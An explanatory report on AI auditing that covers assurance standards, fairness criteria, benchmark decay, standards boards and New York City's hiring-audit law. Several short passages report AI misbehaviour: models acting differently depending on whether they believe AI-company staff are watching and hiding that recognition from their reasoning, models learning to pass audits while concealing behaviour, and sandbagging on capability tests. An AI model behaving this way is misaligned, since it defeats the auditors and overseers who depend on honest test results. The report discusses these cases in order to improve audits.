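# Auditing AI systems: agreeing standards in advance, deciding how much to audit, and carrying audits out

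## What has to be settled before an AI audit can begin?

In an audit, a qualified party systematically gathers evidence about a system or an organisation and judges it against stated criteria. The most familiar kind is the financial audit, in which an outside accountant checks a company's accounts against accounting rules and signs an opinion that investors and lenders rely on. Regulators, companies and researchers now also use the word for examinations of artificial intelligence (AI). An AI audit may cover a single program, such as one that ranks job applicants, or a whole company, such as a chatbot developer, including how it protects its models from theft.

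An audit involves at least three parties. Suppose a vendor sells employers a program that ranks job applicants. The vendor is responsible for the program, an outside firm audits it, and the employers (and perhaps applicants and regulators) rely on the result. If the result served only the vendor, the work would be consultancy. An audit also has an object, criteria, evidence, a level of assurance and a conclusion. Here the object is the program's selections over the past year, and the evidence is the records of those selections. The criteria are the standards the auditor measures the object against, such as a limit on how far selection rates may differ between groups. The level of assurance is how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, and so how far others may rely on it.

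The criteria have to be settled before the auditor sees the evidence. Otherwise the auditor can choose criteria that give the result somebody wants, and even an honest auditor cannot show that this did not happen.

### Audit, evaluation and verification

People who work on AI policy sometimes use "audit", "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "red teaming" (probing a system to see how it goes wrong) as synonyms, and sometimes use them for quite different activities. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk about a review of probably hundreds of such efforts, Miranda Bogen warned that because of this confusion, negotiations stall while people argue over what they are discussing, or legislators pass a requirement that produces box-ticking and false confidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) still treats assessing,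 evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related activities, and reports little agreement about which risks matter most.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers usable definitions of four terms. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification is checking whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. Assessment covers both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both. The paper's own proposal is for auditing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and it also requires the auditor to be a third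 party with deep access to non-public information.

A laboratory that puts a thousand chemistry questions to a model and reports a score of 71 per cent has done an evaluation but not an audit, because nobody has said what score would be too high. The same score could be evidence in an audit if a law or a company policy set a limit of, say, 60 per cent.

Bogen places assessments on a spectrum from exploratory work, in which testers look for harms without predefined boundaries, to specific work, which gives something close to a true-or-false answer about one rule or number. Audits in the strict sense, which test against fixed criteria, fall towards the specific end. They are good at catching departures from those criteria but poor at catching harms that nobody thought to include, which is why Bogen argues that no single approach is enough.

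### When an auditor may accept the work

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the fullest available statement of what has to be in place before an audit. It is the accounting profession's general standard for audits of things other than past financial results. The IAASB writes auditing rules for accountants, but other competent practitioners may also choose to follow the standard. A later edition, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), keeps the core definitions unchanged. The amendments the IAASB (2026) published in January change only the rules on using experts. For work beginning on or after 15 December 2026, auditors must not use a specialist's work if the specialist lacks competence or if threats to the specialist's objectivity remain too large. An accounting firm that hires a machine-learning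 researcher with ties to the developer would therefore have to decide whether those ties rule out using the researcher's work.

Before accepting a job, an auditor under ISAE 3000 must have no reason to doubt that the team can meet its ethical duties, including independence, and must be satisfied that its members are competent. The auditor then has to establish several things about the job itself:

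- The parties have suitable roles and responsibilities.
- The object is identifiable, and people can measure it consistently against the criteria.
- The criteria are suitable, and the intended readers can get hold of them.
- The auditor expects to obtain the evidence that a conclusion needs.
- The conclusion will go into a written report.
- The job has a rational purpose.

If a condition fails and the parties cannot fix the problem, the auditor must decline the audit unless a law requires it. In that case the auditor may go ahead but must not tell readers that the work followed the standard. Offering a weaker form of assurance does not help, because under the IAASB's text an object unfit for a thorough audit is also unfit for a light one. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of the object, the auditor may examine that aspect alone, and may need to warn readers that the report does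 not cover the whole object.

Suitability of criteria has five marks. The table gives each one with an invented criterion for the hiring program that would fail it.

| Mark | What it demands | A criterion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps the intended readers to decide | The program ranks an applicant in under a second, when readers want to know about discrimination |
| Completeness | The result omits no factor that could reasonably affect their decisions | Selection rates for men and women only, when readers also care about race |
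| Reliability | Different auditors in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results | The program treats applicants fairly |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | A threshold that the vendor picked after seeing its own figures |
| Understandability | The intended readers can understand the result | A composite score that only the vendor's engineers can interpret |

Reliability is the hardest of the five to achieve for AI. The IAASB doesn't accept vague descriptions of expectations as criteria, which is enough to rule out a promise to build "safe and beneficial" systems. Two competent auditors could read the same logs and disagree about whether the company had kept that promise.

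### How much confidence the report conveys

ISAE 3000 defines two levels of assurance. In a reasonable-assurance engagement (an engagement is one audit job), the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion that the vendor's statement is correct in all material respects. "Material" means large or serious enough to matter to those who rely on the audit. In a limited-assurance engagement, the auditor accepts a higher risk, does less work and reports in a negative form, saying in effect that nothing came to light to suggest a material misstatement. The definitions attach no percentage to either level. Limited assurance need only raise readers' confidence by "clearly more than inconsequential" amounts.

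Limited and reasonable assurance require different amounts of work. Suppose a developer claims that its staff take no more than 24 hours to review any conversation that a safety filter flags. For limited assurance, an auditor might read the procedure, consider how the company compiles its figures, interview the team and check where errors seem likely. If something looked wrong, the auditor would have to investigate until they had confirmed or ruled out a problem. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must also understand the company's internal controls, evaluate their design and confirm that they are in place, without relying on interviews alone. An auditor who plans to rely on those controls must also test whether they work in practice. Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for frontier developers, with four AI Assurance Levels.

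The standard also distinguishes engagements by who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor, often the developer, measures the system and the auditor examines the resulting statement, whereas in a direct engagement the auditor measures the system. An AI developer that publishes its own test results and asks an outsider to check them has commissioned something like an attestation engagement, so the outsider may not have run any tests.

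Some outside work on AI involves no opinion, and accountants have a separate standard for such work, the IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020). In an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, the client and the practitioner agree on a list of steps, the practitioner carries them out and reports the factual results, and readers draw their own conclusions. Another practitioner who repeated the steps should get equivalent results. The report must state that it gives no assurance, that the practitioner does not vouch for the choice of procedures, and that further procedures might have revealed other matters. The profession's international ethics code does not require the practitioner to be independent for such work, although a law or a contract may.

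Agreed-upon-procedures reports have strict wording. Practitioners may say that they compared, recalculated, inspected or observed something. The IAASB warns them against writing "we certify" or "we verify", because readers may take these phrases for an opinion, and against using "test" or "evaluate" without explaining exactly what they did. Brundage and colleagues, however, use "verified" for a narrow factual check, so an accountant and an AI researcher could misunderstand each other.

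A company that hires a laboratory to run a fixed benchmark and publish the score has bought something close to agreed-upon procedures. This work can be useful and honest, but presenting it as an audit is misleading, because nobody has concluded that the score is good enough or that the benchmark was the right one to run.

### One set of numbers, two verdicts

Suppose the hiring program selects 12 of 40 applicants from group A (30 per cent) and 16 of 40 from group B (40 per cent). Nobody disputes the records, but it is still unclear whether the program disadvantages group A.

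One available criterion is the "four-fifths rule" in US federal guidelines on employee selection, which the government is now moving to repeal. Under the rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially worse outcome for one group (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Here the ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, so the program fails the test. *Title VII and AI* (2023), guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, discussed how existing law on adverse impact might apply to hiring tools that use AI.

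Another criterion is statistical significance, which concerns whether chance alone could easily have produced the gap. Across both groups the program selected 28 of 80 applicants, or 35 per cent. If that were the true rate for everyone, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 40 would be

√(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 0.107.

The observed difference of 0.10 is therefore about 0.94 standard errors (z ≈ 0.94). A difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 35 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.35). By the usual convention, a result is significant only if this probability is below 5 per cent, so the auditor has found no significant difference.

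The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. If 1,360 of 4,000 people are selected from group A and 1,600 of 4,000 from group B, the ratio is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule, but z is about 5.6, far larger than chance would plausibly produce. In the small sample, the program would have passed the four-fifths rule if it had chosen 13 people from group A instead of 12, because the ratio would have been 0.81.

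The two criteria fail in different ways, so neither is simply correct. If both groups had the same 35 per cent chance of selection, luck alone would push one group's rate below four-fifths of the other's in about 45 per cent of samples this size. A significance test raises far fewer false alarms, but if the true rates were 30 and 40 per cent, it would detect the gap only about 15 per cent of the time, so "no significant difference" is very weak evidence of equal treatment. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* found that the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and also flags fair practices a substantial share of the time. The choice of criterion depends on which mistake the people relying on the audit can more easily tolerate.

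Naming the regulation does not fully settle the choice either. The same paragraph of the Code of Federal Regulations adds that a larger gap "may not constitute adverse impact" where the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and that a smaller gap may count where it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Two auditors could therefore cite the same rule and disagree, one reporting a failure under the ratio and the other reporting none under the exception. To meet the test of reliability, the parties would have to write down in advance how large a sample they require and what happens when the ratio and the significance test conflict.

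If they cannot agree, the practitioner can still issue an agreed-upon-procedures report. In it, the practitioner would state that they recalculated the selection rates from the records and obtained 30 and 40 per cent, a ratio of 0.75, but would leave the employer to decide what the figures mean.

### Public standards and private contracts

An audit of this kind requires two prior agreements, which people often confuse. The first is a public agreement on what requirements AI systems or their developers should meet, such as a law or technical standard. The second is a contract between the auditor and whoever commissions the audit, usually the developer.

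Accountants favour publicly agreed criteria. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor may presume that criteria are suitable if they are set in law, or if a recognised body of experts issued them through an open process and they fit the readers' needs. Criteria can also come from a closed industry group, an academic journal or a commercial product, or the parties can design them for a single audit. Such criteria can still be suitable, but the auditor may not presume that they are.

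The contract covers matters that no public standard can set, such as which version of a model the auditor will examine, what period the audit will cover, what level of assurance it will provide and who will read the results. The IAASB wants these terms in writing before work starts. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues report that access to non-public information usually depends on custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the audit's timing, scope and publication.

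Where no public standard exists, the parties to an audit write their own criteria into the contract. This changes what the result means, because the company being audited has helped choose the criteria it is judged against. Under ISAE 3000, auditors consider who selected the criteria and how much room for bias they leave, and an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended readers helped select them. It is unclear who could represent those readers in an audit of a chatbot with millions of users.

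A publicly agreed standard can also lose official support. Employers had relied on the federal selection guidelines for about 50 years when the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded on 9 June that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules. By October the EEOC's proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Experts quoted by Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, nonetheless advised employers to keep analysing adverse impact. An auditor and a vendor can still adopt the four-fifths threshold by contract, but its authority would then come from their agreement rather than from a settled federal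 position.

Settling too much beforehand is risky because a developer that knows every test in advance can prepare for those tests and neglect everything else. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to choose their methods, define metrics themselves and adjust the scope as problems emerge, with safeguards against gaming. The criteria can still be fixed first, as long as the agreement leaves the individual tests open. Similarly, under ISAE 3000, auditors change their procedures when new evidence contradicts their first assessment of the risks, but they may not accept a change in the terms of the engagement without a reasonable justification, or disregard what they found before the change. If a client's records cannot support reasonable assurance, for example, that does not justify changing the engagement to limited assurance.

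## Why is it hard to agree AI audit standards in advance?

An auditor has to know the criteria before seeing the evidence, but people who write criteria for AI often write them for systems that nobody has built yet. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, conclude that a fixed set of standards is the wrong goal and propose a permanent board that keeps revising the standards. Their argument covers both AI standards, which set out what a system or its vendor must do, and AI audit standards, which set out how auditors should work.

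### Writing rules for systems that do not exist yet

Manheim and colleagues give four reasons why standards written in advance fall short. The most obvious is that AI systems change. In less than a year, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's underlying model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then added the ability to read and create images. Later it introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers also change how people can access a model, for instance by letting customers train their own versions. Manheim and colleagues judge that a standard that suited ChatGPT at its release in 2022 would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023.

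New abilities can also appear without warning as developers make models larger. After image generators learned to write legible text inside pictures, for example, auditors needed to ask about biased language in those models as well as in chatbots. Even auditors who know which abilities to worry about cannot tell in advance which ones the next model will have.

Users and outside programmers also find new uses. In early 2023 a programmer released AutoGPT, which runs several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. People had assumed that a model that only produces text could not do this, and according to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit had foreseen the risk or tested for it.

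The last reason is that the technology around a model changes. A model that can write programs may be of no use to a bioterrorist today but become useful once biological design software improves. Confirming that the developer has changed nothing since the last audit therefore doesn't show that the audit's conclusion still holds.

The paper supports these points with examples and does not measure how quickly standards expire, but more recent research fits its argument. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes findings that Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, reported in August 2026. Frontier models behaved differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to, and gave more cautious answers to employees of AI companies, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had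 recognised the person, but newer models no longer do. If an earlier standard had told auditors to look for such recognition in the reasoning, newer models would now pass whether or not they had recognised the person.

A standard's rules about when to test can also go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. If a standard scheduled all testing for the weeks before public release, testing would therefore start too late.

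### Can an outdated standard do harm?

The 2024 preprint of *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* called the creation of auditing standards "not just insufficient, but actively harmful", because it adds to a collection of inconsistent standards that everyone ignores. That would be a reason to stop writing standards altogether. The 2025 journal version says only that current approaches can be harmful, and it describes building standards as important.

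Academic proposals, regulators' requirements and companies' own pronouncements overlap, which causes confusion. Nobody has the authority to declare any of them obsolete, so a developer can cite whichever suits it.

Limits can also become targets. Suppose a standard allows a chatbot to comply with at most 5 per cent of the dangerous requests in a test. One developer's strict filter holds the figure to 1 per cent but annoys customers by refusing harmless requests. That developer now has a reason to loosen the filter until the figure approaches 5 per cent. Manheim and colleagues expect this pressure wherever compliance costs money.

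A third harm comes from developers using audits as a debugging tool. If a team tests a model, trains away the failures it finds and tests again, the model may learn to pass the audit without becoming safer. In the worst case, it could learn to hide what it would otherwise do, although Manheim and colleagues concede that nobody knows how far this will happen. They therefore want audits kept separate from development, and auditors to report the failures they find even if the developer has since fixed them.

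The confusion and the pressure on limits are the stronger part of the case because they don't depend on speculation about how future models will behave. But neither shows that auditors would do better with no standard at all, and the paper doesn't make that comparison.

### A board that keeps revising the rules

The proposed board would work like standard-setters in other fields. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, issues guidance whenever new accounting questions arise, and the US workplace safety regulator publishes letters explaining how its requirements apply to new cases. The AI board would maintain a set of principles and turn them into tests and methods that it could change. Models would have to pass the tests at the outset and again when new concerns or capabilities emerged. If a model did not pass, its developer would have to halt development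 or release. The board would cover AI systems, the governance of the companies that build them, and particular applications. A model that designs dental implants would face stricter requirements than one that designs car parts.

Manheim and colleagues prefer an independent board to direct government regulation because they expect a board to adapt faster. They want companies to take part alongside auditors, regulators and the public, but not to control the outcome. They leave those groups to decide how the board is funded and governed, how it fits in among national regulators, and whether it should accredit auditors or only publish standards.

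A permanent body can still be slow, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology routinely updates its cryptography standards and reports on blockchain technology, yet regulation and standards have not kept up with digital securities. Frequent revision also has drawbacks. A system that passed in March could fail in June without having changed, and readers could not easily compare results from the two months. Each revision would also give companies another chance to lobby for a weaker rule.

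Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would resemble the board in some respects. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report from unnamed sources that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. Its rules would cover how companies test models before release, how they report safety incidents and how outside auditors earn certification. OpenAI said on the record in September that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

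The planned authority would be permanent, but less independent than Manheim and colleagues ask for. They argue that industry-led standards lack credibility, and the authority would have no government oversight. The companies modelled it on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Unlike the planned authority, FINRA has government authorisation, as Brundage and colleagues point out. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta and many developers of open models will probably fall outside the first round of assessments, and that some people in the industry fear the authority could shut out competitors.

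### Fairness criteria that conflict

A fast and fully independent board would still face conflicts between values, which no amount of revision removes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed such a conflict in COMPAS, a program that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend. Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova showed why with one equation:

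FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The symbols refer to one group of people and one yes-or-no prediction:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group for whom the predicted event really happens.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people for whom it happens.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people for whom it happens whom the program fails to flag.
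- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people for whom it does not happen whom the program flags anyway.

The equation follows from counting correct and wrong flags. In a group of N people, the program correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N of them and wrongly flags (1 − p) × FPR × N. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong to correct flags is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Solving for FPR gives the equation.

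Suppose a lender uses a program to predict which borrowers will default. The borrowers fall into two groups of 1,000, and half of group A and a fifth of group B will default. The program has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who will default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters the program flags | 400 | 160 |
| Borrowers who will repay | 500 | 800 |
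| Repayers the program flags | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Flagged borrowers are equally likely to default in both groups, and the program misses the same share of defaulters in each. But among borrowers who would have repaid, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

A standard could instead require equal false positive rates, but then the two groups could not also have both equal PPVs and equal shares of defaulters missed. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 5 per cent with the PPV still at 0.8, the program would have to miss 80 per cent of group A's defaulters. If it still missed only 20 per cent, group A's PPV would have to rise to about 0.94. A flag would then be stronger evidence against a borrower in group A than against one in group B, and the program might not be accurate enough for this. The conflict disappears only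 when the base rates are equal or the program never flags anyone wrongly.

In the COMPAS data, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With those base rates, if positive predictive values and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. More records would not resolve this conflict between the measures, whereas in the hiring example of the previous section, a larger sample would have made it much clearer whether the program treated the groups differently.

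The choice therefore requires judging which error matters most, and that depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a high-risk rating leads to higher bail, a false positive harms someone who would not have reoffended. US federal courts use a different risk score to direct efforts at reducing reoffending, so a flag there may bring help. A single standard for all risk prediction could not sensibly make the same choice in both settings. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, so technical expertise alone does not qualify a board to decide. Manheim and colleagues observe that the people harmed by unfair algorithms rarely take part in writing standards.

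A drafting committee can miss the conflict and require all of these equalities at once. Almost every real system would then fail the audit, unless auditors quietly chose which requirement to ignore.

### Tests that wear out

Fixed tests go out of date even when everyone agrees about values. In January 2025 Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, and reported that the best model scored 8 per cent on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent. That model used tools, so the comparison is inexact, and the rise doesn't prove that anyone trained on the questions, because models have become far more capable. But a safety policy written in early 2025 that required extra safeguards above 50 per cent would have seemed to set a distant limit,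 and a leading model passed it in under two years. The test's makers have also issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, so an audit contract would have to specify which version to use.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects, stopped being useful for other reasons. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. An auditor who relied on the score in late 2025 would have been partly measuring memorization and errors in the tests.

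A developer can gain an advantage from a known test without training on it. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a mathematics test by Epoch AI. OpenAI had undisclosed access to its questions and many of its answers. Suppose a company has five versions of a model, and each would score 50 on average, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the company always releases the version that scores highest, it will report about 53.5 on average, even though no version is better than the others.

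When a test stops being reliable, it matters to an audit whether the test overstates or understates danger. If a high score signals danger, as in a test of bomb-making knowledge, a test that has become too easy will flag every new model. This wastes effort and no longer separates the worrying models from the rest, but auditors can see the problem. If a high score signals safety, as in a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, a leaked test will make every model look safe, and nobody may notice. Tests of dangerous abilities can also miss danger without anyone noticing when a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

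Both problems are forms of Goodhart's Law: once a measure becomes a target, people start to optimise it and neglect what it was supposed to measure. Brundage and colleagues suggest several defences. Developers would promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions and a model's answers without the auditor's consent. Auditors could plant distinctive markers in their test material to detect later whether a model had trained on it. They could also preregister their tests, as scientists do with studies, by writing down the questions, metrics and conditions for success before seeing any results. To stop the developer from preparing for a preregistered test, an auditor could lodge the sealed protocol with a third party and publish only the criteria.

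### Cases the agreement does not cover

Suppose a contract gives an auditor three months to examine version 4.1 of a model, and in the fifth week the developer replaces it with version 4.2. The contract doesn't mention replacements. The auditor wants to test the new version, while the developer insists on the one named in the contract. Careful drafting could have covered this event, but something else that the contract didn't cover would have happened.

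Economists call such agreements incomplete contracts. Oliver Hart and John Moore developed much of the theory, starting with *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). Their premise is that parties cannot describe every future event precisely enough for a court to enforce the terms. The parties will therefore have to renegotiate, and the result depends heavily on who has the right to decide matters the contract doesn't cover. The theory also distinguishes what both parties can observe from what they can prove to an outsider. An auditor and a developer may both see that a model behaved strangely during a test, but a clause about "deceptive behaviour" would be unenforceable if neither could prove to an arbitrator that the behaviour was deceptive.

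The developer usually has more bargaining power than the auditor because it controls access to the system. An auditor that has spent months building tests for one company's model loses most of the value of that work if the company refuses access to the next version. An auditor that foresees this may build cheaper, more general tests from the start, which makes the audit weaker even if the company never refuses access.

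The theory fits audits imperfectly because its basic model has two parties, each looking after its own interests. The people who rely on an audit take no part in negotiating its terms. When the contract turns out not to cover something, the developer and the auditor may settle on a narrower scope that suits them both but leaves those people worse off.

The practical remedy is to agree in advance on who decides disputed questions. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors adjust the scope and giving companies set points at which to correct factual errors and respond to draft findings. Remaining disputes could go to arbitration without holding up the rest of the audit. A standards board could also rule on recurring questions, such as when an updated model counts as a new one.

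### What can safely be fixed early

The case against fixed standards is strongest for numerical thresholds and particular tests, because requirements about how a company works tend to last longer. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how organisations manage AI, dates from 2023. BSI, the UK's national standards body, was still building on it in July 2025, when it published a companion standard for the firms that audit against it (BSI, 2025). SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, came out after ISO/IEC 42001 and lost its usefulness within about eighteen months.

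Process standards last longer partly because they settle fewer questions. A company can keep good records, train its staff, review its risks every quarter and still release a dangerous model. According to an article in Compact, the companion standard, ISO 42006, does not cover assurance of individual AI systems. Finding out whether a particular chatbot will help plan an attack still requires testing that chatbot.

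Principles outlast detailed rules for a similar reason. A requirement to "disclose the safeguards you used in training" still makes sense after developers invent new safeguards, but a rule that companies must state whether they used one named method soon becomes pointless. Manheim and colleagues cite accounting research in which principles-based standards led to better auditing than rules-based ones. But two auditors are more likely to apply a broad principle differently, which is a problem because ISAE 3000 requires reasonably consistent results. Brundage and colleagues say that overly rigid standards lead to box-ticking, while overly flexible ones encourage companies to shop for a favourable opinion. They recommend durable goals with practices that change as AI does, and Manheim and colleagues accept that some mixture of principles and rules is unavoidable.

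Governments face the same problem when they write laws. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call it an evidence dilemma, because acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and acting too late may leave society exposed to serious risks. California's frontier AI law lets companies design their own risk practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices and gives government bodies the power to check. The hope is that this evidence will support better rules later. The AI Security Institute similarly plans to help developers establish best practice first, which could later inform formal standards. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, criticise a draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, for delaying most of its measures by 18 months, about as long as SWE-bench Verified stayed useful.

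An outdated public standard is often better than private criteria that readers cannot inspect. Suppose a system is borderline and each auditor, using their own criteria, has an even chance of approving it. A developer that can consult four such auditors independently has a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one who will approve it (1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.94). Even an outdated public standard reduces this chance, because all four auditors would have to apply the same criteria. If the audit report named the standard and its date, readers could also see what the standard left out.

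AI companies in the United States are already starting to have the opportunity to shop for auditors. In a White House accord of 29 September 2026, large AI companies committed to bringing in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does have this gap. Krywko likewise found in September that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. Even so, Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

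## What happened when laws required audits before the criteria were clear?

New York City and the European Union both required audits before anyone had settled the criteria auditors should use. New York's law covers hiring software, and the EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms. The EU anticipated a similar problem with a later law, the AI Act, and postponed the duties.

### New York City's hiring law

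New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates in the city must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides it by the rate of the most-selected group to get an "impact ratio". If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

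Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The hiring program in the first section, with its ratio of 0.75, would fail the four-fifths rule, but the law would let an employer publish that figure and keep using the program. Publishing it might still be unwise, because a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone who sues under federal discrimination law, as Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance*. They put the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the city's law for a year at $547,500 (365 days at $1,500), and a federal case can cost far more.

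Employers also judge for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring applications. One gives the score 40 per cent of the weight, the interview 35 per cent and experience 25 per cent, so it needs an audit, but the other swaps the weights of the score and the interview, so it doesn't. The second employer's applicants have no way of seeing the weights.

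In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) trace this narrow definition partly to lobbying. In public comments on the draft rules, civil society groups asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the test, as industry groups wanted.

### What employers published

For a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, as if they were looking for a job. They spent up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

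The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the rest are breaking the law, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, so the law changed some behaviour. The sample leaned towards firms that recruit Cornell graduates, and practice may differ in lower-paid work.

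Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for Groves and colleagues' study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Selective posting could easily make published failures this rare. Suppose half of 100 audited tools failed. If employers posted every passing report but only one in ten failing reports, the public would see 50 passes and 5 failures. Wright and colleagues' data fit this explanation but cannot prove it.

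Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and some employers had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53 per cent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the nine low ratios in the earlier study, because each audit contains many ratios and counts towards the 53 per cent if just one is below 0.8.

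Auditors disagreed even about how to calculate the impact ratio. The law makes the most-selected group the denominator, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors differed over which groups could serve as the comparison.

The rules on data gave auditors further discretion. They could use invented "test data" if an employer had too few real records, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. In at least one case the scores came from a random number generator. Random scores treat all groups alike on average, so that audit would have made any tool look fair. Auditors could also pool records from several employers, so a company could post a report containing little or none of its own data. Finally, auditors could leave out any group that made up less than 2 per cent of the data. In Wright and colleagues' sample this removed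 a fifth of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous applicants.

Missing information about applicants caused more trouble than any of this. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they had it for. The researchers worked out how much this could matter. Suppose that an auditor knows of n applicants in a group, of whom the tool selected s, and that x further applicants have not stated their group. If all x belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two limits:

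s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower limit is the ratio if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the ratio if it selected them all. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.90. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45/120, or 37.5 per cent, and the ratio would drop to 0.75. If they were all women whom it selected, the ratio would rise to about 1.08. The published 0.90 therefore doesn't show whether the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

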